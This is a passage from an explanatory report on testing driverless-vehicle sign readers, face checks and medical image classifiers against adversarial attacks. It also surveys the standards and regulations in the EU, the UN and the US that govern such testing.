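The better classifier correctly classified 99.0% of ordinary images. Both classifiers scored at least 93.9% for noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. They did much worse when some parts of the sign became brighter and others darker, as in patchy shade, and very badly when the team added a single ordinary sticker. Combined changes also caused more errors than separate ones. In one test, 94.7% of images withstood a shift in position and 93.0% a change in size, but only 85.5% withstood both together.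 The shuttle's tests therefore need to include combined conditions, such as rain at dusk.

An evaluation could follow the sign collection in *From Snow to Rain* (2026), which covers 12 kinds of difficult condition at five severities each. Artificial weather is only a partial substitute for real weather, however. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, matched artificial rain and snow to real photographs on a few measures of appearance, but cautions that this doesn't show whether the networks would rank in the same order in real weather.

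Still images can also overstate performance. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested existing sign readers on continuous video from a moving vehicle. Their scores on a standard detection measure, which requires both the right label and a well-placed box, were 20 to 30 percentage points lower than on still images. On a small computer of the kind a car might carry, classifying each detected sign took about 20 milliseconds, so five signs would take about a tenth of a second. The manufacturer should run this step on video, using the shuttle's own computer.

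*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) turns an aircraft system's operating conditions into explicit requirements for its test images. If a self-driving shuttle may drive in rain at night, its test set needs pictures of every type of sign in those conditions.

The evaluation should report a table of accuracy for each sign and condition, because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. If 100 of 10,000 test images show stop signs, a network that misses every stop sign can still score 99% overall.

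### Step 3: several kinds of attack

High accuracy in step 2 is weak evidence that a network will withstand attacks. When Berghoff and colleagues allowed small changes to every pixel, the classifier with 99.0% accuracy withstood them on almost none of the images. The other classifier, which was slightly less accurate on ordinary images, withstood them on about half.

*Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) explains why an evaluation should use more than one norm. Kotyan and Vargas attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers without using their weights. The few-pixel attack limits how many pixels can change (L0), and the threshold attack limits how many brightness levels each pixel can change by (L∞). The table shows the share of 100 images on which each attack succeeded against an ordinary ResNet and an adversarially trained one.

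| Limit (pixels or levels) | Ordinary, few-pixel | Ordinary, threshold | Adversarially trained, few-pixel | Adversarially trained, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 3% |
| 3 | 52% | 71% | 52% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 76% | 66% | 25% |
| 10 | 85% | 83% | 86% | 57% |

Adversarial training helped considerably against the threshold attack but hardly helped against the few-pixel attack. Kotyan and Vargas attribute this to the training images, which came from PGD with an L∞ budget. CapsNet, another design, was instead weaker against the threshold attack, which succeeded on 97% of images with a limit of 10, compared with 57% for the few-pixel attack. Each figure comes from only 100 images and could be off by about 10 points, but these gaps are too large to be chance.

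The shuttle's reader needs both kinds of test, a patch attack that represents stickers, and an attack adapted to its own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how to design the adapted attack. The testers study how the defence works and look for a reason it might fail. They then write a loss function that exploits this weakness, choose a method to minimise the loss, and use what they learn to try again.

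MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested their sign-reading defence with attack images that they had computed against fixed networks and then left unchanged, so their reported gains don't show how well the defence would withstand a pattern redesigned to beat it. A weak attack is just as misleading. On Mohan and colleagues' test car, the one-step fast gradient sign method increased the error at the end of the predicted path by only 1.8 to 2.9 m, well below the worst errors under PGD.

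Carlini and colleagues give several ways to check that an attack is working properly:

- A larger budget should increase its success, and a very large budget should reduce the network to guessing.
- An attack with many steps should beat a one-step attack.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference.
- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. If it does worse, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

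*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets can also create a false sense of security.

For each attack, the testers should plot the success rate against the budget. They should also count the images that at least one attack defeats. If three attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 signs, with no overlap, an attacker who can try all three succeeds on 60.

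### Step 4: proofs where they are feasible

Carlini and colleagues prefer a proof to attacks alone wherever a proof is feasible.

For the shuttle, a realistic goal is to certify the sign classifier against one small patch. The manufacturer could also prove that the software never lets a sign raise the speed above the limit stored in the map. This proof is much easier than certifying the classifier, because the rule is a short piece of ordinary code. The rule would make the tape attack harmless as long as the map is correct.

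The report on this step should state the budget, the share of images with a certificate, and the share the verifier could not settle. Leaving unsettled images out of the total makes the network look safer than the evidence supports.

### Step 5: physical tests

Printing, distance and light can make a digital attack fail. Hamon and Junklewitz rebuilt GRAPHITE, a published method for designing stickers that fool a sign classifier. Its developers reported that the stickers worked in 77.53% of simulated views. The rebuilt version's stickers worked in 75.37% of views of the same kinds, but only 54.97% of views of other kinds.

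In a further simulation, the stickers worked in 35% of views when the image was much brighter and in 23% when the perspective changed. With several changes at once, they worked in only 7% to 18%. In a laboratory test with paper stickers on a real stop sign, a small change in the camera's angle could make the attack succeed or fail.

These results suggest that physical attacks are difficult, but they also show how easily an attack can fail in a test for reasons unrelated to the shuttle. If the testers print a pattern badly and the shuttle reads the sign correctly, the test doesn't show whether a well-printed pattern would fool it. The testers should first confirm that the printed pattern fools the sign reader in at least one position. They also need a clean sign and a sign with random stickers for comparison.

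For one pattern, the manufacturer might test four kinds of light, three speeds and three positions across the lane, which makes 36 combinations. Testing three signs in each combination, with five drives per sign, would take 540 drives, or 45 hours at five minutes a drive.

Testers should report how often the network detected each sign at each distance. They should include drives at 50 km/h, not only slow approaches.

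### Step 6: closed-loop tests

An attack can fool a detector in most frames without ever making the car run a stop sign, as in the 2023 simulations by Wang and colleagues. The shuttle's tests should therefore count collisions, missed stops and unnecessary emergency braking, and compare each count with the count from runs without an attack.

Closed-loop tests can also reveal side effects of useful features. Mishra and colleagues' sign reader stores its last five classifications of each sign. Once enough of them agree with high confidence, it locks the label and changes it only if it gets strong evidence against it. This raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points in ordinary driving. If an attacker causes the wrong label early enough, the same rule might keep that label in place, but the team did not test attacks.

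A second sign-reading network may also help less than expected, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Comparing the answers of two different networks, as the runway system does, is a sensible protection against random faults. To test whether it also protects against adversarial examples, the manufacturer has to attack both networks together.

The testers should also replace the sign reader's output in the simulator with the most harmful answer, such as "no sign" at every stop line, which doesn't require designing an attack. If the shuttle still avoids a collision because the map or the LiDAR makes it stop, no attack that affects only the sign reader can cause a collision in that situation. If the shuttle crashes, safety there depends entirely on the sign reader.

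### How many runs are enough

Suppose the shuttle makes n runs under attack and never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
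| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If no run fails, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper limit on the failure rate when the number of runs, n, is more than about 30. One failure in 30 runs would raise the limit from 9.5% to about 15%. Ten drives past the same sign on the same afternoon aren't fully independent, so they support an even weaker claim than the table gives for ten runs.

Small samples also make measured accuracy imprecise. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) used 20 images for each perturbation budget. If a network classifies 10 of 20 correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

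These limits apply only to conditions like those in the sample. Suppose an altered sign fools the shuttle only when the sun is low behind the sign, which happens on one approach in 300. A test of 30 randomly chosen approaches would miss this weakness about 90% of the time. But an attacker can exploit it deliberately by choosing a street that runs west and putting up the stickers in the evening.

Testers should search for the worst conditions first and then repeat the test many times under those conditions. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a deliberate search might find one.

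### Step 7: independent testing

Developers are poor judges of their own defences, as shown by how many have been broken. Carlini and colleagues explain that after months of work on a defence, it is easy to accept a failed attack as proof that the defence works, when the attack failed only because it contained a mistake.

*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a certification scheme whose auditors must be independent of both the system and its operator. The audit team also needs experts in IT audit, cybersecurity and AI. A team that tests the shuttle would also need experts in vehicle testing.

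Independent testers can do little in a short time if the manufacturer gives them only a finished vehicle. According to Carlini and colleagues, one team that attacked published defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them. The shuttle's manufacturer should provide the weights, the code and a simple command that runs the complete reader. It should also let the testers choose their own attacks and keep some secret until the final test. The testers' report should include the attacks that failed, so that later testers can check whether those attacks were strong enough.

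### Step 8: release criteria fixed in advance

The manufacturer should agree on the pass marks with the independent testers before the final tests, because a manufacturer that sets them after seeing the results can choose marks that its product meets. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any standard.

| Test of the shuttle's sign reader | Illustrative pass criterion |
|---|---|
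| 3,000 recorded approaches to clean stop signs, in all permitted conditions | The reader confirms every sign in time to brake |
| 12 kinds of corruption at five severities | At least 95% of each type of sign correct up to the middle severity |
| L∞, few-pixel, patch and adapted attacks | At least 60% of signs withstand all the attacks at the agreed budgets |
| Certificate against one small patch | At least 50% of stop signs certified, with unsettled images counted as failures |
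| Physical attacks in 36 combinations of light, speed and position | The reader confirms the stop sign in time to brake on every drive |
| Hidden stop sign, worst conditions found: 299 simulated runs and 30 on a track | No missed stop and no collision |
| False stop sign, worst conditions found: 299 simulated runs and 30 on a track | No emergency braking |
| Most harmful output from the reader, 299 simulated runs | No collision |
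| Independent attack team with full access for 20 working days | No attack that causes a collision |

The 30 track runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 9.5%. The stronger claim, that the rate is less than 1%, depends on the simulator, so evaluators must also use the track runs to confirm that the simulated shuttle brakes when the real one does.

Some defences make ordinary recognition worse, which is why the first criterion concerns clean signs.

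The manufacturer also needs to decide in advance what it will do if the network fails the evaluation. It might retrain the network, exclude certain roads or cancel the release. If it retrains, the testers need new attacks and new test signs, because the developers now know the old ones.

### Step 9: monitoring and re-testing

An evaluation result applies only to the version of the software tested and the attacks known at the time. The certification scheme in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* therefore requires a new audit after every material change and every two years, when the certification is renewed. Later audits also use data from the system in operation.

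The shuttle's sign reader is easier to monitor because the shuttle passes the same signs many times a day. If the sign reader misses a stop sign that it recognised on the previous trip, the shuttle can save the images and alert the operator. Someone can then inspect the sign before rain or a cleaner removes the evidence. The operator should record every mismatch between the sign reader's output and the map, and decide after how many mismatches to take the shuttle out of service.

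After an update, the testers need to compute new attacks, even if the update changed only how the camera compresses its images. Rerunning the old attack images is a useful quick check, but those images exploit the old weights. The new network may classify all of them correctly and still be just as vulnerable to new ones.

### Adapting the steps to faces and medical images

A bank's face check causes harm when it lets a stranger into an account, so the testers should count how many impostors it accepts at the threshold the bank uses. Instead of driving past signs, they hold phone screens and printed glasses in front of the camera and send false video feeds. The equivalent of a closed-loop test is a complete attempt to open an account and transfer money, including the liveness check and the payment limits. To show that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the bank needs about 30,000 attempts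 without a success, so it has to automate most of them.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023) recommends considering the risk each successful attack creates. The paper covers 18 diseases, and missing a collapsed lung can endanger a patient much sooner than many other errors. The corruption tests can concentrate on differences between scanners and hospitals. The attacks should include altered files and, for software that reads text, hidden instructions. In the final test, doctors use the software as they would at work, and the testers count missed diseases and unnecessary treatments.

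### Objections

The whole evaluation is expensive. Even Hamon and Junklewitz, who are experts in both AI and cybersecurity, needed considerable time and programming effort to reproduce a single published attack. But the manufacturer pays for the evaluation once per software version, not once per vehicle, and can reuse its attack code and simulator. It can also match the effort to the harm an error could cause. Hundreds of track runs are necessary for a driverless shuttle that brakes according to the speed limit signs it reads, but not for a dashboard display that only reminds a driver of the limit.

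No finite set of tests can cover every possible attack, and Carlini and colleagues say that their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. The best answer is to rely less on predicting attacks. The test with the most harmful output covers every attack on the sign reader alone, including attacks not yet invented. It doesn't cover attacks that also mislead the LiDAR or the map, so the manufacturer still has to test combined attacks.

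Developers who know the tests in advance can also train a network to resist only the attacks in them, as the few-pixel results for adversarial training illustrate. Testers can counter this by holding some tests back. *RESBev* (2026) did this for a method for making bird's-eye-view perception more robust. The researchers trained it with five disturbances, including PGD and fog, then tested it on those and five others, including snow, darkness and a different digital attack. That attack, like PGD, makes small digital changes, so a stricter test would hold back a whole category of attack, such as patches or projected light.

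The most serious objection to adversarial testing is that manufacturers might save more lives by spending the money on preventing ordinary failures. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, whereas ordinary perception errors have already contributed to deaths.

Much of the evaluation helps with both attacks and accidents, however. The corruption tests, the closed-loop tests and the test with the most harmful output are useful even if nobody attacks the shuttle. A search for the worst combination of light, angle and weather can also reveal rare accidents that random tests would miss. This reason for testing is much weaker for attacks on individual pixels, because such precise changes almost never occur naturally.

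A manufacturer with a limited budget should fix ordinary failures first and prioritize testing the whole driving system over improving the network's scores against pixel attacks. If it runs a driverless fleet, it must still include some attacks in the evaluation. Every vehicle in the fleet uses the same network, so a pattern that fools one will probably fool the others, and no driver is there to correct the mistake.

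## What standards and regulators require

The clearest legal mention of adversarial examples is in the EU's AI Act, but most of the Act does not apply directly to cars. The rules that do apply to cars cover cybersecurity and safety in general terms and let the manufacturer decide whether to test cars with altered signs.

Manufacturers must follow laws and regulations. Standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, although a manufacturer that ignores them may have trouble defending itself after a crash. Official guidance isn't binding either, but it describes what a regulator expects.

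### Voluntary standards for cars

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. For example, a network can work as its developers built it and still overlook a pedestrian at dusk. The standard requires developers to search for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and estimate how many dangerous situations they have not yet found. It excludes cybersecurity threats.

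ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers deliberate attacks on vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to list what an attacker could damage, rate the harm and feasibility of each attack, and decide how to deal with the risk.

An altered speed limit sign doesn't fit neatly under either standard. If dirt makes a 3 look like an 8, the error falls under ISO 21448. A vandal who does the same with tape is carrying out an attack, but without breaking into the car's electronics. If a manufacturer has separate safety and security teams, each might assume the other is dealing with the problem. Pavlitska and colleagues' combined safety and security analysis is one way to avoid this gap.

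ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. The document extends safety engineering to AI components, including their training data and tests. A network's sensitivity to small image changes is the kind of robustness problem it addresses, whether or not an attacker causes the changes. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also requires an independent assessment of that argument, but it doesn't set a passing score for road tests or adversarial attacks.

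### Type approval and cybersecurity in Europe

Europe uses type approval, which means a government authority has to approve a new model before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority can therefore ask for evidence about adversarial attacks while it can still keep the car off the market. A technical service usually tests the model before approval, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise the approval.

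UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on attacks. In the EU, it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer must have a system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, assess the risks to each car model and show how it has reduced them. An annex lists threats the assessment must consider, including interference with sensors. A manufacturer could argue that this threat doesn't include a sticker on a sign, because the camera still records the sign correctly.

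The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, supported Gao's master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*. Gao judged Regulation 155's treatment of attacks on sensors "somewhat limited" and found that ISO/SAE 21434 does not cover attacks on perception in enough detail. Gao also found that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, does not explicitly address advanced adversarial attacks, and that the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles does not address them thoroughly. The thesis predates the 2026 changes, but the UN has not replaced Regulation 155.

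Approval authorities check each other's work to some extent. At least 14 days before granting a first approval under Regulation 155, an authority must share its cybersecurity information with the others, and they can comment. An authority with doubts could use this procedure to ask how the car reads altered signs, but it doesn't have to.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for the first worldwide rules on fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules did not apply in early December 2026, although the headline of UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) could give the impression that they already did.

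Countries have six months to object to the draft regulation, numbered 185, according to a legal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It would cover cars, buses and lorries, among other vehicles.

The forum also voted for a parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation, under a separate agreement that includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. This text does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires:

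- a safety management system, meaning set procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the company;
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- a safety case for the complete driving task;
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicle enters service.

These requirements resemble several parts of a sound evaluation before deployment. But according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. A manufacturer might test its sign reader against attacks in a thousand simulated drives, or simply argue in a paragraph that such attacks are unlikely. The authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's case is good enough, so it needs staff who know how adversarial tests go wrong.

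Draft guidance on the new rules explains how to judge a simulator's credibility and a safety case, but adds no obligations. A UN working group on cybersecurity has been reviewing the security requirements for automated driving. It will continue until November 2029 and could propose more specific requirements. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

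### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before sale. The road-safety agency, NHTSA, can buy and test cars, investigate defects and require recalls. If a strip of tape can make a car speed, NHTSA could treat this as a defect, but usually only after the car is on the road.

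No federal standard sets a minimum for how well an automated driving system must recognise its surroundings. NHTSA's voluntary cybersecurity guidance from 2022 advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, false LiDAR signals and inputs that cause machine-learning errors. It describes these threats more explicitly than the binding rules for cars do.

NHTSA proposed many rule changes in 2026, mostly to remove obstacles for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. In March and April, the proposals covered standards for features such as windscreen wipers and the placement of tyre information. In June, it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in such vehicles. On the same day, it withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*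 (2026). In October, it proposed new rules on lighting.

On 30 July, NHTSA also gave Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) lists the eight standards from which Zoox is exempt, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and glass, and not what the software recognises. However, the exemption lets NHTSA issue operating authorisations that can change as the technology matures. The agency could use them to ask for adversarial tests, but only from Zoox, which can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

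NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million project to collect data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, so a standard based on this work is probably years away. The agency is updating its technical guidance too, and its announced topics include emergency services, safety management, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. In July, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory. Such a law would bring the United States closer to the UN approach, but a safety management system does not guarantee that anyone tests how a car responds to altered signs.

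### The EU AI Act and its indirect route to cars

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity measures must guard "where appropriate" against adversarial examples, which the article defines as inputs designed to make a model err (European Commission, *Article 15*).

In the article, *robustness* mainly concerns errors and faults, while attacks come under *cybersecurity*. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that machine-learning researchers use *robustness* for both. Good results in fog and rain therefore do not show that a company meets the requirement on attacks. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which analysed the proposal for the Act, says that this requirement applies to the whole AI system,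 not just the network. A manufacturer could therefore meet part of it with a safeguard outside the network, such as a rule that no sign can raise the speed above the limit stored in the map.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act divides existing product laws into two lists. Medical devices fall under the first, Section A, and must meet the Act's requirements directly. Cars fall under the second, Section B, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in Section B products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, leaves it to vehicle law and the other Section B laws to incorporate matching requirements "in due course" (Council of the European Union, 2026).

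The Commission must first draft new technical rules for vehicles that reflect Article 15, and approval authorities must then apply them. Until that happens, a car maker has no duty under Article 15.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must adopt machinery rules that apply by 2 August 2028, but the statement on the other Section B laws contains no such date.

A new provision lets EU countries allow real-world tests of these products against the Act's requirements, including Article 15, provided they have a testing framework with safeguards. This could give authorities experience with adversarial tests on cars before any vehicle rule requires them.

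The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties:

| AI system | New date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Components of products in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason stated in the law for the delay is the late arrival of technical standards. Without them, "appropriate" has no numerical definition, so a developer doesn't know whether a robust accuracy of 60% is enough or which perturbation budget to use.

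A company that sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a newly made diagnostic system in 2030 that never had to meet Article 15.

### Medical software

Current EU device law requires manufacturers to manage the risks of their software and protect it against unauthorised access, but it does not name adversarial examples. Article 15 will cover them from August 2028 for AI devices that need outside assessment. The organisation that already checks the device, called a notified body, will check the AI requirements in the same procedure. Until August 2027, the Commission could still limit these requirements where device law already gives equal protection.

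In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic software before sale, so medical devices have an official check that cars lack. Since 2023, federal law has required makers of connected medical devices to show that they have processes to keep the devices secure and deal with new vulnerabilities. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends threat models and penetration tests. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also names model evasion, another term for attacks with adversarial examples, but does not set a perturbation budget or a pass mark.

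Protection against unauthorised access does not stop the dishonest doctor in Finlayson and colleagues' fraud scenario, who is authorised to open the image file.

### Banks and face checks

The AI Act classes a bank's credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. That exemption includes the face check at a bank login, even though it faces the most direct adversarial attacks of any banking use. The Act also exempts fraud detection, another likely target.

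Other EU rules partly fill the gap. Payment rules that have applied since 2019 require a very low probability that a biometric check accepts the wrong person. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial companies to test their systems. Those that supervisors select must undergo a simulated attack based on real threats at least every three years. The testers could include patterned glasses or a false camera feed, but the law does not require this.

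US bank supervisors have long treated such systems as a matter of model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a wrong or misused model. Their 2011 guidance calls for validation by people independent of the developers and for tests over a range of inputs, but it doesn't mention inputs designed to cause an error. A bank could follow the guidance and test its cheque reader on thousands of blurred cheques without trying an adversarial one.

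The most concrete test method for face checks is ISO/IEC 30107-3, a voluntary standard on presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a mask, photograph or other object. Testers measure the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine and the share of genuine users it rejects. They report the first rate separately for each kind of object, because a fraudster will choose the one most likely to work. If a system accepts 1 of 100 printed photographs and 8 of 20 pairs of adversarial glasses, the combined rate is 7.5%, but the rate for the glasses is 40%.

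The standard does not set an acceptable rate or require testers to include adversarial glasses. It covers only what happens in front of the camera, so it does not apply to perturbations in an image file or to a false video feed.

### General methods

Two further documents are voluntary and apply to any sector. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published as NIST AI 100-2, defines the kinds of attack and reviews the defences. A regulator could use its terms to write a clear threat model, but it does not provide a test procedure. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, with an overview of methods in its first part (2021) and guidance on using mathematical proofs in its second (2023). Neither part specifies how large a perturbation a car's network must withstand.

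| Sector | Binding duty in late 2026, or date | Adversarial test | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, EU | UN Regulation 155 | None prescribed | Approval authority, before sale |
| Driverless vehicles, UN | Regulation 185, from about the end of January 2027 if adopted | Left largely to the safety case | Approval authority, before sale |
| Cars, US | Federal safety standards and recall duties | None prescribed | Manufacturer before sale, NHTSA afterwards |
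| Medical AI, EU | Device law; Article 15 from August 2028 | Attack named in Article 15, test not prescribed | Notified body, for devices that need one |
| Medical AI, US | Security duties for connected devices | Attack named only in draft guidance | FDA, before sale |
| Credit scoring, EU | Article 15 from December 2027 | Attack named, test not prescribed | The provider, then supervisors |
| Bank face checks, EU | Payment and resilience rules | Not named | Financial supervisors |

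### What the rules leave out

None of these rules sets a perturbation budget, a list of attacks or a maximum acceptable attack success rate. None specifically requires a closed-loop test in which an altered sign stands beside the road and the authority records whether the car stops. Nor do they require the manufacturer to compute new attacks after a software update or publish how its car performed. Buyers therefore have no official figures for comparing how easily two cars can be fooled. Independent research may not help either, since Wang and colleagues report results for cars on sale without identifying the cars.

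### For and against a mandatory test

The main argument for a mandatory test is that manufacturers otherwise choose which attacks to consider and judge their own defences. Even researchers have often overrated their own defences, and a company with a release date has less reason to look hard for failures. The company also doesn't bear all the harm from a failure, because a car that runs a stop sign may injure people who never chose to buy it.

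Existing law contains similar tests. The US standard on automatic emergency braking requires cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians in specified situations, with tests at up to about 100 km/h, and it also tests for false activations. A regulator could add tests with altered and fake stop signs to such a standard without creating a new kind of rule.

NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to delay the same standard from 2029 to 2031 for most manufacturers. Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, reports that recent cars still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in the agency's preliminary tests. Cars that hit ordinary obstacles in the dark are a more urgent problem than adversarial attacks, which have no confirmed case in traffic, and both compete for limited test tracks and engineers.

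Rules also change too slowly to keep up with attackers. The US brake standard dates from 1995, and NHTSA did not propose dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars until 2026. If a regulator had made the stop-sign stickers of 2017 a legally required test, manufacturers might have trained their networks to recognise exactly those stickers. Their cars would pass every year but remain vulnerable to newer patterns. An official pass could then do harm, because the public would take it as proof of safety.

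Physical attacks are also hard to reproduce. A faded print or cloudy weather can make an attack fail, so two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same car. A manufacturer whose car failed the test would have good grounds to challenge the result.

These objections are strong against a fixed list of patterns but much weaker against a rule about outcomes. A regulator could require the test with the most harmful output, in which the vehicle must avoid a collision whatever its sign reader outputs. That test needs no printed pattern, so it does not go out of date when someone invents a new one. For attacks that affect several sensors at once, the law could require independent testers and leave the list of attacks to guidance that the regulator can update every year.

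The argument for such a rule is strongest for driverless fleets and weak for a dashboard display that only shows the speed limit. Regulation 185 would already let an approval authority ask for this evidence as part of the safety case. In the United States, NHTSA could ask Zoox for this evidence through the operating authorisations, but would need a new standard to require it of every manufacturer.
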